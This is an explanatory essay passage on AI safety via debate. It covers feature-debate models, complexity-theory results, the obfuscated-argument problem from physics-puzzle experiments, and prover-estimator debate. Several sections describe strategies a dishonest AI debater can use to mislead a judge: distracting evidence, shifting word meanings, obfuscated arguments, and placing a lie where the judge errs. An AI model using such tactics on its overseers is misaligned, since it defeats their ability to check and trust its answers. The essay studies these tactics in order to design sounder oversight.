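Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and they then take turns revealing true features until each has revealed N. The judge knows how likely each possible world was at the start and has the patience for exactly these 2N features. After hearing them, the judge's estimate is

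f̂ = E[f | the revealed features],

the average of f over the worlds that fit what the debaters revealed, weighted by probability. The answer closer to f̂ wins, and the debate error is the distance between the winning answer and f(w).

If f depends on at most N features, the debate is truth promoting. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, which makes the judge's estimate exact, so a false answer can't beat the true one. But if f depends on N + 1 features, the error can reach the maximum of 1 in the worst possible world, and for some questions it averages 1/2 over all worlds.

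### Questions that defeat the judge

Some questions are unfair because one answer takes longer to prove than the other. Suppose a grant goes ahead only if all five referees approve it. Each referee approves half of all applications, independently of the others, and all five have approved this one. Ines argues that the grant will go ahead, Jon argues that it won't, and each may reveal two referees' decisions. Ines reveals two approvals, and Jon reveals two decisions about a different application. The judge still doesn't know three of the decisions, so the judge estimates the probability that the grant will go ahead as (1/2)³ = 1/8. The true answer is 1, so the error is 7/8 even when both debaters play their best.

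With three referees, the judge would have ended at 1/2. To get the maximum error with a single missing feature, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability and ask whether all the features equal 1. An unseen feature then has zero probability of equaling 1, so the judge settles on 0 even when the truth is 1.

The debate in the grant example fails badly in the worst case, but it tracks the truth on average. If any referee has refused, Jon reveals the refusal and the judge gets the answer right. Only one application in 32 has five approvals, so the average error is 1/32 × 7/8, or about 2.7%. A judge who heard no debate and kept the initial estimate of 1/32 would have an average error of about 6%.

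The judge could also have reasoned as the sceptical Hana did. Jon knows every decision and would have revealed any refusal. Since he revealed none, all five referees must have approved. This reasoning is only safe if the judge knows that Jon has seen all five decisions. The judge in feature debate draws no conclusions from the debaters' choices, which is why the unfair question works so well for Jon.

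Scepticism helps less when no single feature favours either side. Suppose five switches control a light, which is on if an odd number are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until every position is known. Even if each debater has four turns, the one who would lose from full disclosure can keep one switch hidden. Both debaters therefore do best to answer 1/2, but the truth is always 0 or 1, so this kind of question produces the average error of 1/2.

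The judge may also swing between confidence in one answer and confidence in the opposite one. Suppose each switch is up only 1% of the time, but all five happen to be up now. Before the debate, the judge gives a 5% chance that the light is on. As the debaters reveal the switches one by one, this changes to 96%, 3%, 98%, 1% and finally 100%, because the judge keeps expecting the remaining switches to be down. Kovařík and Carey call such debates unstable.

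A debater can also use up the debate's limited turns with distracting evidence. Suppose an applicant accused of misconduct loses the grant unless an inquiry has cleared them. Because accusations and clearances are both very rare, they hardly affect the judge's estimate before anyone mentions them. Once Jon reveals an accusation, the estimate falls almost to zero, and Ines has to use a turn to reveal the clearance.

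Suppose Jon knows of five accusations, all of which inquiries have dismissed, and each debater has five turns. Without the accusations, Ines would have just enough turns to reveal the five approvals. If Jon speaks first, she spends every turn showing that an inquiry dismissed his latest accusation, and the judge's estimate ends at about 1/32, where it began. If Jon speaks last, his fifth accusation goes unanswered and the estimate ends near zero. Kovařík and Carey point out that he could do even more damage with an accusation that takes several turns to rebut.

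### When the arguments are independent evidence

Feature debate works better when each argument is separate evidence for or against a conclusion, as is roughly true when someone chooses a car. Let X = 1 if a used car is reliable and X = 0 if it isn't. Once X is known, learning one feature of the car must not help the judge predict the others. The true answer here is the probability that X = 1 given all the evidence.

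The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). By Bayes' rule, hearing feature j changes the judge's log-odds by

evⱼ = log [P(wⱼ | X = 1) / P(wⱼ | X = 0)].

These changes add up, so the strength of an argument doesn't depend on what the judge has already heard. One debater will give the strongest arguments for reliability and the other the strongest ones against it. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the total strength of the arguments the judge hears on each side, R⁺ and R⁻ the total strength of those that remain unheard, and p₀ the log-odds at the start. Then

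judge's final log-odds = p₀ + E⁺ − E⁻,

true log-odds = p₀ + (E⁺ + R⁺) − (E⁻ + R⁻).

The judge's log-odds are therefore wrong by R⁺ − R⁻, the difference between the two sides' unheard evidence. If the two amounts are equal, they cancel and the log-odds are exactly right.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and the arguments for the car have strengths 3, 2, 1 and 1, while those against it have strengths 2, 1 and 1, measured in base-2 log-odds. If each advocate presents their two strongest arguments, the judge hears a total of 5 for and 3 against, which gives log-odds of 2, or a probability of 80%. All the arguments together would give log-odds of 3, or about 89%. The two results differ by 1 because the unheard arguments total 2 for the car and 1 against it.

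But independence doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose the case for the car consists of 20 weak arguments of strength 0.5, and the case against it of two arguments of strength 3. If the judge hears two arguments from each side, their total strength is 1 for and 6 against, and the judge thinks the car has a 3% chance of being reliable. After hearing all the arguments, the judge would put the chance at 94%. A short debate favours a side with a few strong arguments over one with many weak ones.

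Kovařík and Carey note that the judge can set an upper limit on this error if the debaters give their strongest arguments first, because each side's remaining arguments can then be no stronger than its last one. If only K features matter, the judge's log-odds differ from the true log-odds by at most s(K − 2N), where s is the strength of the stronger of the two sides' last arguments. For the first car, this limit is 2 × (7 − 4) = 6, far above the actual error of 1. A judge can also stop early once the losing side could no longer catch up in its remaining turns.

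Debate also does well on a question whose answer changes gradually with the features, if each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. The debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time. Kovařík and Carey's proof implies that after each debater has taken 55 turns, the error is at most about 0.6% of the greatest difference the features could make to the answer.

### When speaking last makes a difference

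In the debate about the rarely raised switches, whoever speaks last wins. Each debater has two turns. If the debater arguing that the light is on speaks last, they can finish by revealing a switch that is up, or something irrelevant if the judge is already convinced, which leaves the judge at least 96% confident that the light is on. If the other debater speaks last, the judge ends up at most 5% confident that it is on.

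Kovařík and Carey use this gap as a warning sign. Let δ be how much the judge's final estimate changes depending on whether the debater arguing for the higher answer or the one arguing for the lower answer speaks last. If a coin toss decides the order, every answer between the two estimates is equally good for the debaters. The true answer is at least δ/2 from one end of this range, so the worst optimal answer is wrong by at least δ/2. With the switches, δ is at least 0.91, so the error can reach at least 0.45.

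A large effect of speaking order is a good reason to distrust a debate, but a debate can also mislead the judge when order has no effect. Order makes no difference in the grant example with five approvals, where the error is 7/8, or in the version with evenly balanced switches, where it is 1/2. It also makes no difference when the evidence is independent, yet the judge of the second car was badly wrong. In real debates, the first speaker may also have an advantage because first impressions stick, which could partly hide the benefit of speaking last.

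### Lies, biased judges and the cost of evidence

Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of feature debate, reasoning that the opponent would point them out and the judge could check. If the judge can't check anything and statements carry no penalty, debate may be useless. The debaters can then make the same statements and win the same prize whichever answer is true, so their best strategies and chances of winning are also the same, and the judge learns nothing from the outcome. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) contains a similar theorem, in which even the best judge can't guarantee fewer errors than by ignoring the debate. The theorem assumes debaters of unlimited ability. Less able liars may contradict themselves, and the television example shows how much a judge can gain from checking a single claim. Debates over long computations, which the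 next section explains, also rely on checking a single claim.

The judge in feature debate also starts with the right probabilities. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong ones. A judge who thinks that referees approve only one application in ten would end the grant debate with a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/8. This bias would do no harm if Ines had time to reveal all five approvals, but only because the model's judge accepts whatever the debaters reveal. Real judges may resist evidence they dislike or misjudge whether an argument is valid. Debaters might even bribe the judge or make threats, including empty ones that the judge believes.

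Finally, debaters in the model know everything and can reveal it at no cost. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing evidence is costly, a judge can be worse off with more advocates. An advocate who thinks the judge is mistaken expects other advocates' evidence to correct the mistake too, and so has less reason to disclose their own. Each may leave disclosure to the others, like the free-riding debaters in Handfield and colleagues' model.

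Advocates with opposed interests may not search equally hard for evidence if one has more to gain. A company fighting for a billion-pound merger will probably look for more evidence than a small competitor that opposes it. Kusterer and Wambach (2019) found that a judge can sometimes make better decisions by restricting the subjects on which the parties may present evidence. With fewer subjects to investigate, the two sides may search more in total and more equally.

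## How a judge can check a long computation through debate

In the debate about television channels, the judge avoided mistakes by checking a single claim, because the second debater would point out any lie by the first. Computer scientists have extended this idea by working out which questions a judge with little time can settle correctly when two far more powerful debaters argue over them.

"Little time" here means polynomial time: the number of steps the judge takes must grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as n² for a question of n characters. Trying every combination of n items takes 2ⁿ steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

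Suppose a charity has received 100 donations, and someone asks a judge whether any of them add up to exactly £10,000. The judge can't try every combination. But if an adviser names seven donations that reach the total, the judge can add them up in a minute, without trusting the adviser. Problems like this, where a judge can check a written proof of "yes" in polynomial time, form the class NP. A "no" is harder to prove, because the adviser would have to show that every combination misses the target.

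Suppose the question is whether Black can force a win from a given position in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. A written proof would have to cover every reply White could make. But two perfect players could settle the question by playing on. If Black can force a win, Black will win, and even a novice can check that the moves were legal and count the score.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a standard theorem, each of these problems is equivalent to a game in which two players take turns for a polynomial number of moves and a judge can identify the winner in polynomial time. Irving and colleagues classify these problems by how much the judge hears. In the table, q is the question, H is the judge's polynomial-time rule, ∃x means "there is a statement x such that", and ∀y means "for every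 reply y".

| What the judge hears | Condition for the answer "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One statement | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| A statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

### Finding one false number among 1,024

Kim says a larger charity's 1,024 donations add up to £50,100. Leo knows the true total is £50,000. The judge has no time to add up the list, so Kim must give separate totals for the first 512 donations and the last 512. The two totals have to add up to £50,100, so at least one is false. Kim gives £24,000 for the first half, which is correct, and £26,100 for the second, which should be £26,000.

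Leo names the second half, and Kim has to split it into two groups of 256. Again at least one of her subtotals is false, and Leo names a group with a false subtotal. After ten such steps, Kim is making a false claim about a single donation. The judge, who has only had to add ten pairs of numbers so far, checks that one record.

If Kim's total is correct, she can give correct subtotals at every level, and Leo will have no false subtotal to name. But if she reaches the correct total from two false subtotals whose errors cancel, Leo can still beat her. An honest debater therefore has to get the intermediate figures right as well as the answer.

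Doubling the length of the list adds only one step. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. After n halvings, the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

The method also works for the steps of a computation. Kim states what the computer's memory contains at the end and at the halfway point, Leo says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must finish within 2ⁿ steps or repeat itself forever. Halving 2ⁿ steps to one takes n rounds. With 300 bits of memory, the computation could have more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the debate would need only 300 rounds.

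This doesn't work if chance affects the steps. Kim could claim that a simulated coin landed heads 1,000 times in a row, and Leo could not fault any single toss. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### The 2018 theorem and its cost

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the correct answer after polynomially many statements. To prove this, they write the problem as a game of alternating moves. The debater arguing for "yes" chooses the moves marked ∃, and the other debater chooses those marked ∀. The "yes" debater can then force a win exactly when the answer is "yes".

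The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. The fastest method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a quadrillion, and the honest debater needs the subtotals too. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They do conclude from the theorem that, in principle, the judge's limits need not restrict what a debate can settle.

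Their experiment with handwritten digits, in which debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, tested whether rivals would give a weak judge more useful evidence than random selection would provide. It did not test the theorem, because the players never broke a claim into smaller ones. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The players were not trained. Before each move they searched 10,000 possible continuations, using the judge's network to predict its verdict. For each image the liar tried all nine wrong digits, and the honest player got credit only if every lie failed.

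When the judge saw four random pixels instead of six, it was right 48.2% of the time. The honest player won 85.2% of the four-pixel games if the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, but 59.7% otherwise. When the liar won a six-pixel game with commitment, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, it could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues blame a rule that let players reveal only pixels on the pen stroke. An honest player with the right answer could lose under this rule, because showing that a digit isn't an 8 would have required revealing a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

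### Why human judgement calls for a second debater

Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known that a single untrusted adviser can also convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. The judge rewrites the problem as equations and asks the adviser random questions about them. This method requires the judge's rule to be a known formula, so it can't be used for questions such as whether a contract clause is ambiguous, for which nobody has a formula.

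Researchers therefore model human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. With an oracle, the method with one adviser no longer works for every problem, but the theorem about two debaters still holds because its proof doesn't depend on how the judge's rule H produces its answers.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able AI systems, one of which is truthful. They show that one adviser is enough for some oracles with a simple algebraic structure, and also when changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the result. Suppose a false result could arise only if more than 1% of the answers were wrong. A judge who checked 500 answers at random would then have a less than 1% chance of finding no wrong ones. But if a single wrong answer could change the result, as with Kim's total, random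 checks would be nearly useless, and a second debater who knows where the error is would save the judge an enormous amount of work.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the work the honest debater has to do. It starts with a plan in ordinary language that takes T steps, some of which need human judgement. One debater, Alice, carries out the plan and writes down every step. The other, Bob, either accepts the result or names one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step and, if necessary, asks a person about it.

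If human answers are fixed, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, not much more than the T steps it takes to carry out the plan. The number of questions people must answer does not grow with T.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions but experts don't have time to read every draft. The debaters also need to know how people would judge each passage. They predict this from what they have learned, so only the judge's questions take up human time. The theorem assumes these predictions are very accurate.

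Alice must not be able to change her story once Bob has named a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow cross-examination, in which Bob and the judge can question separate copies of the AI system playing Alice. The copies can't see each other's answers, so they will struggle to keep a lie consistent. Without cross-examination, the debaters can still halve the computation as Kim and Leo did, but the judge's workload grows with the memory the task needs.

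People also disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats human answers as probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. Bob disputes her estimate, so the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

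Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long plan. The theorem therefore requires that errors of at most δ in each human probability change the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. The judge then needs a number of human answers proportional to K², regardless of the plan's length. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this figure.

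The fixed number of human answers can still be large. With K = 1, the protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, which is too many for anyone to run the debate as written. Brown-Cohen and colleagues probably chose their constants to keep the proof simple, and far fewer answers may be enough.

Both versions cover only work that people could read and check in full, given enough time, so they don't cover conclusions that an AI system reaches without reasoning people could follow. They also leave open what happens when a liar's argument is so long that an honest opponent can't find the flaw, which the next section discusses.

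### How much of a debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge reads. The Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect in a debate that the honest side can always win. These bits may come from the transcript or the disputed material.

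Suppose a circuit of s simple gates can compute the answer, and each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If she has lied about the answer, at least one output won't follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of that gate. The judge reads this number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. Therefore

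DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, and 20 of them only say where to look.

The judge must also read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the material. Each bit the judge reads can lead to either of two places to look next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ possible places to look, and these must include all n bits. For example, a judge who reads two bits always starts in the same place and then looks in one of two others. That makes three possible places, too few for a question that depends on four bits. Letting the judge choose at random lowers the minimum by at most about three bits.

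The main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with fixed extra information supplied for each question length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that so few bits are enough by adding steps to the end of the 2018 debate. Alice writes out the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The judge then checks one step of that calculation instead of doing all of it.

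Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge would need only around 20 queries, each reading one bit, to check a million bits of material, however complex the problem, but 20 is the lower limit. If the judge's calculation needs a circuit of n² gates, where n is the number of bits of material, their proof guarantees that 43 queries are enough. Doubling the material adds only one or two queries.

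The implications for human time are less clear. A person can't judge three isolated bits of a contract, and may have to read several pages of definitions to understand one sentence. The measure also excludes the length of the transcript and the debaters' work, both of which may be very large. The unsolved problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include how to handle debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values.

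### From theorem to practice

Narrowing a dispute to a single step already works in software. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for customers who pay other companies to train neural networks. If two companies return different results for the same job, a referee finds the first training step where their results differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the network.

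The referee reaches the right result if at least one company is honest. Honest companies must also get identical results, but different chips can round numbers differently. So Arun and colleagues wrote routines that perform every addition in the same order, which added about 60% overhead when training a small language model.

People are much less consistent than these routines, and a judge who is nearly always right may still be easy to fool. Suppose the judge reads 1,023 of the charity's records correctly but misreads one donation of £10 as £110. Kim can put her whole £100 lie into that record and report every other record truthfully. Leo then has to lead the judge to that record, so Kim can win every time even though the judge is right about 99.9% of the records.

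Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that human judges share many biases, and that these biases persist over time. It lists systematic human error as an open problem for debate.

The judge may also lack the knowledge to check the final step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The judge might still be able to see that one line follows from three others without knowing what the terms mean, though Irving and colleagues doubt that people would do this reliably. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over people will probably come less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world. If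 so, a debate may end with a factual claim that the judge can't check, even if the claim is short.

Debaters also have to play well. If Leo names the false half 95% of the time at each step, he has only a 60% chance of exposing Kim's lie when the debate covers 1,024 numbers, and a 36% chance when it covers a million. He could try again, since one false record is enough to refute her. Three attempts would raise the 60% chance to about 94%, but only if he doesn't keep making the same mistake. Lechner and colleagues note that an AI system won't necessarily learn a winning strategy just because one exists.

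Finally, the question has to break into parts that the judge can put back together. A total meets this condition because the judge only has to add the parts. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether debate works when the judge has to weigh different kinds of evidence in a more complicated way.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a computation's result depends on each part. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even without knowing which ones, Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding one if he picks from the 66 at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error may be enough to overturn it, and Bob's chance of finding that error is 2%.

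In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can therefore win by showing that Alice's claim depends too heavily on small errors. Otherwise he picks a part of the claim, Alice breaks it down, and they continue until a person can judge what is left. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a part that leads to a false claim at each of five levels, he needs at most about 1,000 attempts on average to find one. With 99 parts at every level, checking everything would mean judging 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

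The protocol offers no guarantee for a claim that depends on every step, such as a long mathematical proof. Even a claim that a comfortable majority of the evidence supports may be less secure than it looks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine related pieces of evidence. If 40 of Alice's 66 papers rely on the same faulty survey and the judge doesn't recognise the fault, the judge will approve whichever of the 40 Bob picks.

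## Arguments with errors that the honest debater cannot locate

Leo could expose Kim's false total because he always knew which half of the list contained the error. When researchers had people debate harder questions, the honest debater often knew that the other side's argument was wrong but couldn't find the error.

### Debates about physics puzzles

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. A non-expert judge had up to ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be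 right more than 90% of the time, because it was looking for rules that gave the honest debater a clear advantage.

Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team therefore looked for the tricks that let liars win and changed the rules to stop them. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, which appeared in December 2020, list the main changes:

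| The dishonest debater's trick | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, each round takes up one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
| Changing what a word means from round to round | The opponent can question a copy of the debater that hasn't seen the later rounds |
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
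| Returning to the same question again and again | Choosing the next claim costs a debater points |
| Calling a 98% chance 99.99%, which looks better 98% of the time | Points depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The second trick came up in a debate about an iceberg with air inside it. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's "displacement" increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, and in that sense an increase needn't make the water spill over. The liar could switch between this meaning and one that included the air, depending on which step the opponent attacked. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed questioning a teammate who had read only the earlier rounds.

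None of these rules helped in a debate about two water pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. She was sure that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer. By Bernoulli's principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which suggested that one pipe had a higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

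### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose a liar argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, and the conclusion follows only if all of them are right. Exactly one step is wrong, but each looks 99% likely to be right. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so she knows that some step is wrong. If she challenges one at random, the judge will find nothing wrong with it 99% of the time, and the liar will win.

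Splitting the argument in half doesn't help an honest debater who can't tell which half contains the mistake. If Leo had been forced to guess at each of his ten steps, he would have reached a false record in only about one in 1,000 debates.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The liar can build one without knowing where the mistake is. In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The liar then defends each claim the same way, using new statements. After seven rounds there are 128 claims. Only one is false, and each looks more than 99% likely to be true.

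In an ordinary debate, A also has to sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing an A that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. As far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they studied. The evidence comes mainly from their own attempts, since they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes.

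### Why the judge can't just reject such arguments

A judge who rejects every long argument that depends on all of its steps will also reject some sound ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for their physics questions, they had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the final claims. An expert may know the answer from experience, or from a short argument that uses concepts the judge lacks. To convince the judge, the expert has to replace either of these with many smaller steps.

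Checking a few steps tells the judge very little. Suppose a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one mistake. If the judge checks one step and finds it correct, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.3%. After checking 50 steps and finding no mistake, it is 67%, and the judge has to check 95 steps to reach 95%. The debaters' statements don't help either, because whether or not the argument is sound, one debater says that all the steps are right and the other says that there is a mistake somewhere but can't point to it.

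Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is not prime. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater gives a proof that the test works. The liar divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater would have to find a factor to identify which of these claims is false, and that may take far too long. The liar can then say that the proof of the test must also contain a mistake somewhere.

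They don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so the liar's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that the proof is sound. But they saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if the debaters could find a single mistake in it by searching, or if it would take many mistakes to make its conclusion false. This is much weaker than the 2018 theorem, which covers all of PSPACE but assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano replace PSPACE with MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also use random numbers. Doubly-efficient debate stays within this limit because the honest debater has to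 write out the whole argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the second debater doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They proceed as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
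2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks the subclaim she wants to press, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

If Bob gave a claim probability p, Alice's reward in that round is proportional to

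a(v − p),

where a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In the last round, v is 1 if the human judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. In earlier rounds, a computer draws random answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities, and v is what these answers imply about the claim. Alice can therefore profit if Bob's new estimates don't fit his previous one. She also gets a small starting reward if an answer drawn from Bob's first probability matches hers. Later rounds count for more, and whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

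Suppose Alice uses the argument with one wrong step in 100. Bob says the conclusion is certainly false, exactly one step is wrong, and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being right, and his estimates are consistent with each other. If Alice picks a step and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 if the step is right and loses 0.99 if it is wrong. Since she doesn't know where the mistake is either, she gains nothing on average.

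But if Alice knew which step was wrong, she could say that Bob's 99% was too high and gain 0.99. The protocol therefore works only if Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. Irving makes this point in a discussion of the protocol and adds that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Why the argument has to be stable

A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when all 100 steps are right. The size of the rewards depends on a number ρ (rho), explained below. If ρ = 4 and Alice splits the claim only once, she earns 1/16 (about 0.06) when she and Bob are both honest. If Bob lies, she loses this reward and gains only 0.01 for showing that one of his 99% estimates was too low. Bob therefore does better by lying, and Alice can't earn the usual reward for honesty even though her argument is sound.

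In the earlier example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it. If 66 really do and Bob says that the claim is false, his estimates must allow for at least 17 errors among the 66. His best option is to spread them evenly, giving each of the 66 about a 74% chance of being right. Alice can pick any of them and gain about 0.26, so lying doesn't benefit Bob.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a much larger error in the conclusion. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, M the rule that turns them into a conclusion, and z′ a set of answers that may contain errors. Then, for every ε > 0,

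if P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε.

In words, if each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. The argument about the papers meets this condition with ρ = 4. The argument with 100 necessary steps needs ρ = 100, because if one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is always wrong. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem that the 2026 version corrects.

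### What the theorem guarantees

An honest Alice needs a ρ-stable argument in which she can answer every subclaim correctly. With such an argument, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if she splits claims d times, however much computing power Bob has.

For a dishonest Alice, the theorem says that some Bob can keep her average reward close to what her share of correct answers would earn, even if her arguments are unstable. This Bob needs on the order of

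q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²

operations, each of which may consult a copy of Alice. Here q is the number of subclaims in each split, n is the length of the question and η is how much extra reward Alice may still gain.

Bob's work is thus a multiple of Alice's, whereas the older rules might have required him to solve a problem that neither of them could solve. But the multiple can be enormous. With five splits into five subclaims each and ρ = 2, the formula gives more than 10¹⁴ operations for each bit of the question, ignoring constant factors, to guarantee that Alice is right about 95% of questions. The complete argument would have only 3,125 final claims. The protocol provably takes less computation than checking every claim only for much larger arguments.

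The theorem also doesn't show how to find this Bob. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth, which requires already knowing the right answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob has to fit his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues remove both limits with the protocol that lets Bob reject arguments that depend too heavily on small errors. This protocol covers the same stable arguments, but its guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

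### How much does this change?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version to other AI safety researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. They stressed that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice has no stable argument, she still can't gain by lying, but she may not be able to win by telling the truth. They left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

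In a comment, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed and said that most experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who has written about debate with Irving, asked Barnes why she thought so little had changed. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should consider it important news that these now threaten only a true answer's chance of winning. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem this way, because a judge could already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

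Barnes is right that the protocol doesn't rescue the honest physics arguments, if they really depend on every step. But a judge has to recognise suspicious arguments before ignoring them. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's estimates provide a way to recognise them, and Alice has a reason to look for a more stable argument. How much that helps depends on how often she can find one.

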